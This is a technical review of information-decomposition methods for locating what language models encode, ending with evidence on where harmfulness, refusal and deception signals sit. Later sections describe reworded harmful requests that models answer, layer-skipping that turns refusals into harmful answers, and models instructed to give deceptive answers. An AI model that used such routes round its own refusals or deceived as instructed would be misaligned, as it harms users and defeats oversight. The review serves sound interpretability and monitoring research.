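McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method whose lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With $N$ samples, there is at least a 96% chance that this bound will be no higher than $2\ln N + 5$ nats, which is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples.

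The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If 10,000 samples contain no repeated value, the source might have a few hundred million possible values or infinitely many, and we can't tell which from the sample. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Proving that a cell contains 500 bits about a prompt's text would take about $10^{74}$ samples.

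Information about a yes-or-no decision is much easier to estimate, because the decision's entropy is at most 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, which for a decision gives the earlier bound from a probe's loss. If a probe is 95% accurate and always assigns 95% probability to its guess, 1,000 new examples are enough to estimate the bound of 0.71 bits with a standard error of about 0.03 bits.

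Redundancy is easier to prove than synergy. If probes on two cells each predict a yes-or-no decision accurately, the cells must carry some redundant information about it. Proving synergy requires showing that neither cell provides the information alone, and low probe scores can't show that. In practice, a claim of synergy is relative to a class of probes, such as linear ones.

### Making the problem smaller

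A researcher can group cells before estimating. Dividing the text into five spans, such as the system prompt and the user's request, and sampling eight layers gives 40 groups and only 780 pairs. The result depends on where the spans begin and end. For example, the bit about whether the stored and typed digits match counts as unique to a span if both digits are in it, but as synergistic if they are in different spans.

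Riedl and Rosas list several other shortcuts. One is to calculate only the parts of interest, such as the information one cell provides that all the others together do not. This requires one comparison per cell, but the other 6,399 cells contain about 26 million numbers, far too many for any of these estimators. A more realistic option is to compare a cell with a few others where an auditor could also place a monitor.

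Another shortcut is to decompose every pair and average the results for each cell. Averaging can hide strong but rare relations. If a cell has 1 bit of synergy with one partner and none with the other 6,398, its average is 0.00016 bits. A pairwise decomposition also misses any synergy that needs three or more cells.

O-information summarises a whole set of variables in one number:

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\big],$$

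where $X_{-i}$ means all the variables except $X_i$. It is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. Three copies of a random bit give +1, while two random digits and the verdict on whether they match give −1. It needs only $2n+1$ entropies, so the number of terms grows slowly, although the entropy of many cells together is still hard to estimate.

The drawback is that equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out, as they do in $R - S$. O-information also has no target variable. If three cells all record the topic of a prompt, they raise $\Omega$ by the entropy of the topic, even if the topic has no bearing on the decision. Many cells in a language model share content of this kind, so a positive value may have little to do with refusal.

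### Checks on an estimate

Shuffling the labels shows how much information an estimator gives when there is none. The researcher assigns the decisions to prompts at random and repeats the whole procedure, including any clustering and training. In the example with 10 bins, this would give about 0.071 bits for the pair, exposing the bias. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a value chance alone can produce. With 20.5 million pairs, a 5% threshold would still produce about a million false positives, so it is safer to choose promising pairs on one set of prompts and test them on another.

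Shuffling all the labels tests only whether the cells carry any information about the decision. To test for synergy between two informative cells, a researcher can exchange the second cell's vectors among prompts with the same decision. This preserves each cell's relation to the decision but breaks any other link between the cells. Some synergy may survive, because a second reading with independent errors makes the first more reliable. For this reason, the two 95% copies have 0.17 bits of synergy under both MMI and Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. In the XOR network, the exchange removes all the synergy. A drop in synergy after the exchange is therefore evidence that the cells encode something jointly.

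Testing probes on new prompts prevents memorised labels from counting as information, as long as the new prompts don't reuse the old templates. But it can also underestimate synergy, because a probe on two cells has twice as many weights to learn as a probe on one and may miss synergy when data is limited. The estimate of −0.01 bits in Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing results is an error in this direction. Plug-in estimates of synergy tend to be too high and held-out probe estimates too low, so a result that appears with both is more convincing.

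Researchers should also compare definitions, since MMI can give positive redundancy where Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives zero. They should repeat the training with different random seeds too. Kleinman and colleagues trained their probes from five random starting points, and the standard deviations on the small examples were between 0.001 and 0.016 bits. These standard deviations measure how much the results vary between runs, but not any error that every run shares, such as BATCH's tendency to count synergy as redundancy.

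Testing estimators on a case with a known answer can expose errors they share. A researcher could build prompts like the access-code example, in which the two digits' cells in the bottom row have 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy. If an estimator misses that bit, its failure to find synergy behind a refusal is weak evidence that there is none.

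## What have information decompositions of trained models found?

Researchers have begun to apply these estimators, and simpler scores based on the same ideas, to trained models. They have reported synergy in the middle layers of language models, in the last layer of vision-language models and between the premises of student essays. The meaning of each finding depends on the sources and target chosen. Only one of the seven studies below takes a model's own decision as the target, and none compares individual cells at different positions and layers.

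### A synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families about sixty short prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting a sentence's grammar to writing a poem. For each of the 100 tokens in a reply, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of every attention head's output vector, which gives a series of 100 numbers per head. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts, the small alternative networks inside its feed-forward blocks, instead of heads.

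The sources are two heads, and the target is the same two heads at the next token. An extension of PID called integrated information decomposition splits

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

into 16 parts, because information of any of the four kinds at one token can become information of any of the four kinds at the next. The researchers use two of these parts. One is redundant information that stays redundant, as when both heads have long outputs throughout a list and short ones afterwards. The other is synergistic information that stays synergistic. Suppose each head's output is long or short at random, but two heads that match at one token always match at the next, and two that differ always go on differing. Neither head predicts anything alone, while the two together predict whether they will match. The paper measures redundancy with Williams and Beer's $I_{\min}$.

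The researchers averaged each head's synergy over all its pairings and did the same for redundancy. They ranked the heads on both and subtracted one rank from the other. In every model, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the layers at both ends were the most redundant. They call the middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar finding in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

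The difference between a head's synergy and redundancy ranks shows how it compares with other heads, but not whether it has more synergy than redundancy. Suppose three heads have 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits of redundancy. The third head ranks highest for synergy and lowest for redundancy, so it counts as the most synergistic, although it has ten times as much redundancy as synergy.

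### Damaging and training the core

The researchers then switched off heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token probabilities more than switching off heads in random order did. In another test, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least.

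They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the more synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the more redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs of each kind. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments show that the score picks out heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because of their synergy. The most synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, so each experiment also compares middle layers with outer ones. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position.

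The theory doesn't settle this either. Erasing a source removes its unique and synergistic information about a particular target. Here the decomposition's target is the future lengths of two heads' outputs, while the ablations measure changes in the text. High synergy about those lengths doesn't necessarily mean high synergy about the text.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that other researchers could remove middle layers with little loss because the tasks in those studies didn't require much integration of information. But in their own tests on the same sixty prompts, many of which ask for simple grammar or arithmetic, removing synergistic heads still had a large effect on next-token probabilities.

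### Why the core doesn't locate a decision

A vector's length leaves out its direction. Suppose a head writes the vector $v$ when the model is about to refuse and $-v$ when it is about to comply. The vector carries all the information about the decision, but its length is the same in both cases and carries 0 bits. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list reducing each vector to its length among their limitations.

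The study also can't compare token positions. It uses each token of the reply as one sample for estimating how two heads vary together, and the final score averages over all of them, so the results are broken down only by layer and head. The researchers suggest that pointwise versions of the measures, which give a value for each token, could later show when heads combine information on a particular prompt.

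Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also measured persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, which they call "composition" and "preservation". In Qwen3-8B-Base, working on school mathematics problems, heads with high composition scores again clustered in the middle layers. When they measured only the feed-forward blocks' contributions, composition rose gradually towards the later middle layers. Including attention produced a more distinct peak.

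This supports the pattern but not its interpretation, because both studies measure the lengths of head outputs over time. Zhang and colleagues' other experiments give more evidence about content. They built sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule (ABBA) with different words. Using one vocabulary, they trained a probe to recognise the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. A linear reader can therefore identify the rule from those layers' updates without relying on particular words. These results locate some content by layer, but they come from probing, not from the decomposition.

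Their interventions agree with the earlier ablations. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing heads with high composition scores reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it moderately, and removing heads with high preservation scores reduced it least. They also skipped whole layers. In one version, they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt and let it work normally during the reply, so any change in the reply had to come from losing what the layer would have written at the prompt's positions. Across their interventions, removing middle-layer components had larger effects than removing others. The prompt-only version separates a layer's effect at prompt positions from its effect at reply positions. A researcher could use the same design with refusal as the outcome.

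### Pictures and questions

Xiu and colleagues use a vision-language model's decision as the target, meaning the answer it chooses, whether or not that answer is correct. Their sources are the embeddings of the picture and of the question. These are two groups of positions in the bottom row of the grid, so the study shows only coarsely which part of the input the decision depends on. It covers 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and uses Bertschinger and colleagues' definition.

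Redundancy and the picture's unique information were small in most cases. On the MMBench and POPE question sets, models with more synergy between picture and question were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74. On a medical set the correlation was 0.43, and on a set about relations between objects it was 0.36, which was not statistically significant. Several models come from the same family, so the 26 results aren't independent.

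As a check, the researchers removed the picture and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell more for models with higher synergy, with a correlation of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This is weaker support than it seems, because the synergy estimate already uses runs in which noise replaces the picture, so both measurements depend on how much the model relies on the picture.

To study layers, Xiu and colleagues applied the model's own output step to the activations after each layer, a method known as the logit lens. The sources stay the same at every layer, and only the target changes. A high value at layer 20 therefore means that the answer read out after that layer depends on the picture and question together, not that cells at layer 20 hold parts of the answer that must be combined.

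The researchers describe three phases. Information about the answer first appears in the middle to late layers. The question's unique information then builds up and peaks just before the last layer. In the last layer, this unique information drops sharply while synergy jumps, which they interpret as the final fusion of picture and text.

The evidence for this sequence is limited. Of the six models selected for the layer analysis, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B are missing from the plots because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions at their intermediate layers. InternVL3-2B is plotted but lacks the final drop. The full sequence therefore appears in three models, two of which are versions of LLaVA-1.5.

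The method could also produce part of the pattern. A model learns its output step for the last layer, so applying that step to earlier layers may give poor readings even when the information is there. Also, when the possible answers have a combined probability below 0.3, the researchers replace the model's probabilities with equal ones. This prevents weak guesses from looking like information, but it also sets the information to zero at any layer where the readout gives the answer letters low probabilities. Both effects would make information seem to appear late and change abruptly at the end.

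The source vectors may also affect the estimates less than the framework implies. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, the estimated synergy was 1.112 whether the researchers summarised the embeddings by their average, their maximum or the last vector. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the estimate depends almost entirely on the model's answers with the full input, the picture alone and the question alone.

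Those answers may not be consistent with a single probability distribution. In an example with four options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives each option a 25% chance when noise replaces the question, yet the decomposition assigns 0.60 of unique information to the picture. If the options were equally likely beforehand, a picture that leaves them equally likely would provide no information about the answer.

### Mixed heads and hallucination

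In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study why vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture. They score each attention head at each step of the reply, which comes closer to a map over both positions and layers.

For each head they calculate four outputs: with the normal input ($H_{11}$), with noise in place of the picture ($H_{01}$), with noise in place of the text ($H_{10}$), and with noise in place of both ($H_{00}$). They define a synergy score from the similarities between these outputs:

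$$1 - \text{Sim}(H_{11},H_{01}) - \text{Sim}(H_{11},H_{10}) + \text{Sim}(H_{11},H_{00})$$

The similarity of $H_{11}$ with itself is 1, so this has the same form as the interaction effect in patching. Like that effect, it can be negative, and Qin and colleagues say that it is not a true measure of synergy.

The researchers identify "synergy heads" by elimination, without using this score. They set aside heads that have little effect, heads that depend mainly on the picture and heads that depend mainly on the text, then apply the label to the rest. "Mixed heads" would be a clearer name. They also use "redundant" in a different sense, for heads whose outputs have little effect, whether or not another head has the same information.

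Individual heads changed type as the model wrote different kinds of words. The model tended to hallucinate words when the balance between picture and text in the mixed heads moved away from its usual value. Hallucination was less closely related to the number of picture heads and the strength of their signal.

The researchers used this to correct the balance between picture and text during generation. If a mixed head's content is 20% visual and the target is 50%, they multiply the picture's value vectors by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the text's by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This reduced hallucinations in several models, which suggests that the balance affects what the model writes, although it doesn't show that joint information, in PID's sense, is responsible.

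### An audit of unlearning

Goel and colleagues compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Their target variable is whether an example belongs to the data to be forgotten. They call the redundant part residual knowledge and the original model's unique part unlearned knowledge. The table gives their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of fictional author biographies, with the sum added.

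| Unlearning method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The sum of unique and redundant information should be the same in every row, because it equals everything the original model's activations provide, and all five methods start from the same original model. Instead, the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The Gemma and Qwen models show similar increases. If the original Llama activations provide 0.89 bits, the first row is missing 0.26 bits. All of the missing information could be residual, which would raise the row's residual figure from 0.41 to 0.67 bits.

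Goel and colleagues' estimate is a lower bound on mutual information, so they treat a high score as proof that forgotten information remains, but a positive lower bound would not show that unlearning had failed. The text alone determines whether it is on the list of data to forget, and a model's activations almost certainly identify the text. An unrestricted decoder could therefore recover the label from any model, including one that never trained on the data.

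The comparison with a retrained model provides better evidence. A model trained from scratch without the biographies had a residual score of only 0.002 bits, which means logistic probes could extract very little about the label from it. The 0.41 bits remaining after gradient ascent therefore probably reflect earlier training. It makes sense to interpret the score as the information a linear probe can use, relative to this baseline.

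The subtraction error mentioned earlier could be large here. Suppose the original activations provide 0.9 bits, of which 0.5 remain after unlearning. If the estimated redundancy is only 0.1 bits, the estimate of unlearned knowledge is 0.8 bits instead of 0.4. This could happen if unlearning only made the activations noisier, because the estimator penalises disagreement between its two probes.

An ordinary linear probe on the unlearned model is a more direct test of whether information remains. It measures all the information that can be extracted linearly, whether or not the original model represented it in the same way. Goel and colleagues ran such probes at every layer and could still identify the texts the model was meant to forget after each of the main unlearning methods.

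The residual score predicted the success of attacks that restore forgotten knowledge better than a standard test for training data did. Its correlation with attack success was 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for the standard test, and was higher in all six comparisons.

They also use the two probes to decide when the model should decline to answer. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the probes on the old and new models assign to "forgotten data", the risk score is

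$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

It is 0.82 for probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, and 0.12 for 0.95 and 0.17. Declining to answer high-risk questions raised the measured quality of forgetting after RMU from 0.72 to 0.83. But computing the score requires the original model's activations for every question, so the developer would have to keep running the model that still contains the data.

The decomposition compares two versions of a model at one layer, so it doesn't show where in the model the information remains. Goel and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest repeating the audit for each layer or head.

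### Steps of reasoning

Other studies decompose text instead of activations. Halder and colleagues detect repeated steps in written reasoning by taking the current step and all the previous steps as sources and the final answer as the target. They call a step repetitive if its redundant information exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information by an adjustable margin.

A single solution gives only one sample, so another language model produces up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers but the same steps. A small, separate text encoder turns each step and answer into a vector, and the vectors are sorted into 10 clusters. The estimates therefore describe what this encoder captures from the text and do not use the reasoning model's activations.

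Fifty samples are very few for 10 clusters per variable. If two steps had no relation to the answer and all clusters were equally common, each step would still appear to provide about 1.2 bits of information about the answer, and the two together about 2.8 bits. More clusters raised the estimates in the researchers' sensitivity test, which used 1,000 versions of a problem. For one step, synergy rose from 0.12 bits with 10 clusters to 0.34 bits with 20. As with finer bins, some of this rise may be sampling error.

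The method had modest accuracy on a dataset in which annotators had marked redundant steps. It was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for comparing the vectors directly and 48.4% for a measure of how much each step adds.

Halder and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between repetition and the length of the reasoning. Their measure for a complete solution counts the repetitive steps, so solutions with more steps have more chances to score highly. Their training experiment is more informative. They trained models on different selections from a set of 1,000 problems with two solutions each. Models trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy.

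This is a decomposition over positions only in the sense that each step occupies a span of the text. It can show that two spans give a reader the same information about the answer, but not which span the model used or whether its activations already determined the answer before it wrote either one.

### Premises and claims

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a Llama model to measure information in text. In 325 examples from student essays, the sources are two premises and the target is the claim they support. The model calculates how much more probable the claim becomes given each premise alone and both together. The paper decomposes this information using minimum mutual information (MMI).

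On average, the two premises gave 0.63 bits per token of redundant information about the claim, 0.32 of synergistic information, and 0.20 and 0.19 of unique information. Under MMI, this synergy means only that adding the weaker premise to the stronger one helps predict the claim. The researchers also compared the information from both premises together with the sum of their separate contributions. The difference was −0.34 bits per token, so on average the premises provide less together than the sum, although the researchers interpret the synergy as showing that they provide more.

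Goodall and colleagues decompose each example separately, and apart from the negative values discussed below, only the stronger premise in an example can have unique information. That may be the first premise in some essays and the second in others, so the two unique averages don't mean that both premises usually contribute unique information.

Some individual parts are negative. In one example, a premise about avoiding sluggishness has −0.78 bits per token of unique information about the claim that "keeping our pace higher is important". On its own, this premise lowers the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording. The other premise has 0.30 bits of unique information, redundancy is zero and synergy is 2.61, so the two premises together make the wording much more probable. Information about a single outcome can be negative, although its average over all outcomes can't. Unrestricted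 MMI would have assigned the −0.78 to redundancy. The published numbers are consistent with a rule that sets negative redundancy to zero, which moves the negative value to the unique part.

In a control that paired claims with random premises, redundancy fell from 0.63 to 0.12. The decomposition therefore responds to the relation between claim and premise, though its individual parts need careful interpretation. The main results also held for two other language models.

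The approach could also work for studying decisions. A researcher could measure how the probability of a refusal changes when the model receives only the system prompt, only the user's request, or both. This would show which parts of the input provide information about the decision, but not where the model then stores it.

### The case for a common framework

The studies use similar words for quite different quantities:

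| Study | Sources | Target | Measure | Compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Lengths of two heads' outputs | The same lengths at the next token | Integrated decomposition | Layers and heads |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lengths of two heads' outputs | The same lengths at the next token | Integrated decomposition | Layers and heads |
| Xiu and colleagues | Picture and question | The model's answer, read out after each layer | Bertschinger and colleagues' definition | Layers |
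| Qin and colleagues | Picture and text | One head's output | Differences in similarity | Layers, heads and reply positions |
| Goel and colleagues | Activations before and after unlearning | Whether the text is data to forget | Probes that must agree | Versions of a model |
| Halder and colleagues | Current and earlier reasoning steps | The final answer | Bertschinger and colleagues' definition | Spans of text |
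| Goodall and colleagues | Two premises | A claim | MMI | Spans of text |

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should base claims of emergence in AI, meaning that a whole has properties its parts lack, on information decomposition. The table supports part of their case. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues find the last layers redundant, while Xiu and colleagues find a jump in synergy at the last layer. These results are compatible because the first concerns the lengths of head outputs over time and the second concerns how an answer depends on a picture and a question. They seem to conflict if both are described as showing where a model "integrates information", without specifying the sources and targets.

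So far, studies using information decomposition share terms more than measurements. Even when two studies use the same definition, their values aren't comparable if the sources and targets differ. Much of the practical evidence also comes from interventions, such as damaging heads to show that they matter and using attacks to show that forgotten knowledge can return. The decomposition helps researchers choose what to test and state exactly what a result is about, but a high synergy score alone doesn't establish that a model combines information to make a decision.

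None of the seven studies decomposes information about a safety-related decision, such as refusal or deception, over both positions and layers. Qin and colleagues come closest, but their scores don't measure information about whether the next word will be a hallucination. A small study of refusal would be feasible with existing estimators. Two positions, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the prompt, and eight layers would give 16 cells, or 120 pairs of cells. A researcher could estimate each pair's redundant, unique and synergistic information about refusal, then patch the cells to find which ones the model uses.

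## Are harm recognition, refusal and deception held at one position or many?

The evidence on where models hold information about harm, refusal and deception comes from probes, activation clusters and interventions, not from information decompositions. Many of the results are AUROCs, which give the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

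### Harmfulness and refusal in the prompt

A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close the user's turn and open the reply. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing. The whole request is available at both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, and the researchers looked for what changes between these two positions.

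At each position and layer, the study separately averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. It then checked which average was closer to the activations of the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. This produced the pattern described earlier, in which the exceptions group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. Of the positions tested, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

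*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* could not have shown this, because it filtered both kinds of exception out of its data.

Grouping by distance shows which difference is largest in a cell, but a smaller difference can carry just as much information. Suppose one number in a cell is 10 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. An accepted harmful request, at (0, 1), is then 1 away from accepted harmless requests, at (0, 0), and 10 away from refused harmful ones, at (10, 1). It is grouped with the accepted harmless requests, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

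Something like this seems to happen at the end of real prompts. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studies models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. Li and Harris trained a linear probe for harmfulness at the last prompt position in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The layer 16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe scored the prompt as harmful but the model still gave a harmful answer, so the probe was not simply detecting refusal.

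Usable information about harmfulness is therefore present at the end of the prompt as well as at the end of the instruction. Some of it is probably duplicated across the two positions, but the AUROC of 0.946 alone isn't enough to prove this. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, that AUROC corresponds to about 87% accuracy on a balanced set, just below the 89% at which two equally accurate probes must share information.

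### Is the second signal really refusal?

Zhao and colleagues raise the objection to their own clusters that the end of the template might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then accept a harmful request because it had misclassified it as harmless. To test this, they appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that classifies a request as harmful should now begin its reply with "Certainly", a word of agreement.

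Zhao and colleagues then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. The harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". The refusal direction, taken from the end of the template, generally left it at "No". Either direction made the model refuse ordinary requests. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama2.

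The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive, because a direction that merely promoted refusal words should not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because if that direction promotes words such as "No", the answer would stay the same whatever the model judged. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may only elicit refusal tokens, and say its name mainly describes its function. The location of this signal may therefore show where the model represents the opening words of a refusal rather than where it decides to decline.

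### From recognising harm to refusing

Li and Harris also tested the layers above the readable signal by changing whether a single one ran while the model processed the prompt. In six prompt–layer pairs, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one pair, running a skipped layer did the reverse. In one of these cases, the layer-16 probe strongly indicated harm, but skipping layer 21 alone made the model comply.

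Another 170 refusals persisted when a layer was skipped. This could mean that several layers can each sustain the refusal, as with noising in an OR arrangement, or that most of the skipped layers contributed nothing to it.

A broader experiment compared the prompt's positions with the reply's. A layer-skipping version of the model gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the requests in one benchmark. Running all the skipped layers at the prompt positions reduced this to 9.6%, while running them only at the reply positions reduced it to 36.4%. On a set of prompts with a harmful-answer rate of 50.0%, restoring a single layer, either 18 or 20, at the prompt positions reduced the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 32 there had no effect, and neither did restoring layer 18 only at the reply positions.

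In this model, then, much of the computation that leads to refusal happens at the prompt's positions, in layers above the one where harmfulness is already readable. Part of the effect may be a general tendency to refuse, because restoring the prompt's layers also raised refusals of harmless requests from 12.0% to 27.6%.

Li and Harris also patched one cell by taking the layer-16 vector at the last position of a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws and putting it into a run on a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials", then explained repairs. A random vector of the same length didn't produce this opening. The patched cell could push the model towards refusal words, but the topic evidently came from elsewhere, probably from the earlier positions, which the patch left unchanged. This example suggests that refusal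 and topic may be held at different positions, but a single pair of prompts can't show how common this is.

### Harmfulness during the reply

A model can also register harm after it has started to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from the two prompt positions and from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested three more model families.

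The experiment used harmful requests reworded so that the model would answer them. At the prompt positions, some of these requests activated only the harmfulness direction, some activated only the refusal direction, and some activated neither. During the reply, most of them activated the harmfulness direction about as strongly as plainly harmful text, including some that had not activated it in the prompt. Requests disguised as code activated it only moderately.

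The reply positions therefore provide information that a linear reader could not extract from the prompt positions. This information may not have been present earlier, because the reply adds harmful text that may be easier to recognise than a disguised request. The target also changes from whether the request is harmful to whether the text being written is harmful.

Chua and colleagues use the cosine between the signals' directions to measure how separate the signals are. At the prompt positions in Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. In Qwen, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Both directions come from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so only the token position distinguishes harmfulness from refusal here. The names of the two directions are based on Zhao and colleagues'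 experiments.

For the reply, the calculation needs care. With $\bar h$ for an average activation, the two directions are

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Both reply signals include the average for harmful replies, but with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine between the signals would be −0.5. The reported cosines at layer 27 are 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Both are well above −0.5, which suggests that the signals are less separate than the cosines alone indicate, even in Llama.

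The cosine similarity between directions at two positions doesn't measure how much information the positions share. Two positions can hold the same bit along perpendicular directions, because an attention head transforms whatever it copies. They can also hold unrelated information along parallel directions if the activations along those directions vary independently.

The evidence best supports the view that information about harmfulness is present at several positions: the end of the instruction, the end of the prompt and the reply. For refusal, it supports a signal that forms late, at the template tokens, through computation in several layers. The evidence doesn't show whether the end of the instruction already contains usable information about refusal, or whether the model uses each copy of the harmfulness signal.

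A decomposition could address the first of these questions using prompts in which harmfulness and refusal are independent. If one position held only harmfulness and the other only refusal, each would have 1 bit of unique information about the pair under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, as in the example of the verdict and the language. If the end of the prompt held both, the end of the instruction would have no unique information, and a monitor could ignore that position. Finding out which copies the model uses would still require patching.

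### Truthfulness

Most probes for truth read the last token of a statement, often the full stop. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) lists this as one of three flawed assumptions in the field. The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia". A probe at the full stop works only if the model carries the signal forward to that token, which it may not do.

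Their alternative treats a statement as a bag of token vectors. A bag counts as positive if at least one of its vectors does, so the researchers don't have to choose the position in advance. Training has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier that separates the most informative vectors in positive bags from everything else.
2. Label the highest-scoring vectors as positive and the rest as negative.
3. Train an ordinary linear probe on these new labels.

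They combined three such probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented places, drugs and words. Across 16 models and three datasets, they found that common probes gave no reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

This is good evidence against relying on one fixed probe, but it doesn't show that truth is missing from the last token. The new method also adds a third class and treats uncertainty differently, so its advantage may not come from the choice of positions. In the second training step, only tokens in the part that completes the claim can become positive, so the training partly determines where the method locates truth. Last-token probes also make confident predictions on words such as "the" and "city", before the text has made a claim. They were never trained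 on such positions, so this shows a failure to transfer.

In the bottom row of the grid, the city and country together determine whether a statement is true, just as the stored and typed digits together determine the verdict in the access-code example. If a dataset uses each city and each country equally often in true and false statements, neither name alone gives any information about whether a statement is true.

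Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a transformer can turn this joint information into something readable at one position. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, and another subject and attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random, so the truth of the first pair helped to predict the second. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute for $x$, and let $e$ and $u$ be the directions for subjects and attributes. In a simplified case, any position that attends to both $x$ and $y$ receives

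$$\zeta = \alpha\,(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x) + \beta\,(u_{g(x)} - u_y).$$

For a true statement, both brackets are zero, so $\zeta$ is zero. For a false one, $\zeta$ is not zero, but its direction depends on the subject and attribute, so no linear probe can separate true from false before normalisation. Normalisation rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, which leaves the other components larger when $\zeta$ is absent. One of those components is otherwise the same for every statement at that position, so a linear probe can use its size to separate true from false.

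The same signal arises at the attribute and at the subject that follows it, because both positions can attend to the first pair. Several cells can therefore hold the same information without copying it from one another. The model is far simpler than a real one, but it gives reason to expect that information about truth is redundant across positions.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements were true, with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to deceive, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the deceptive one, so it usually gave the wrong answer as instructed. On negated statements, its accuracy fell only to 32%.

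Linear probes at the last position before the answer predicted what the model would say under all three instructions, most accurately near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The difference between Llama's activation features on truthful and deceptive prompts changed most sharply around layers 10 to 15. The researchers infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which word the model chooses, but note that probes can't prove this.

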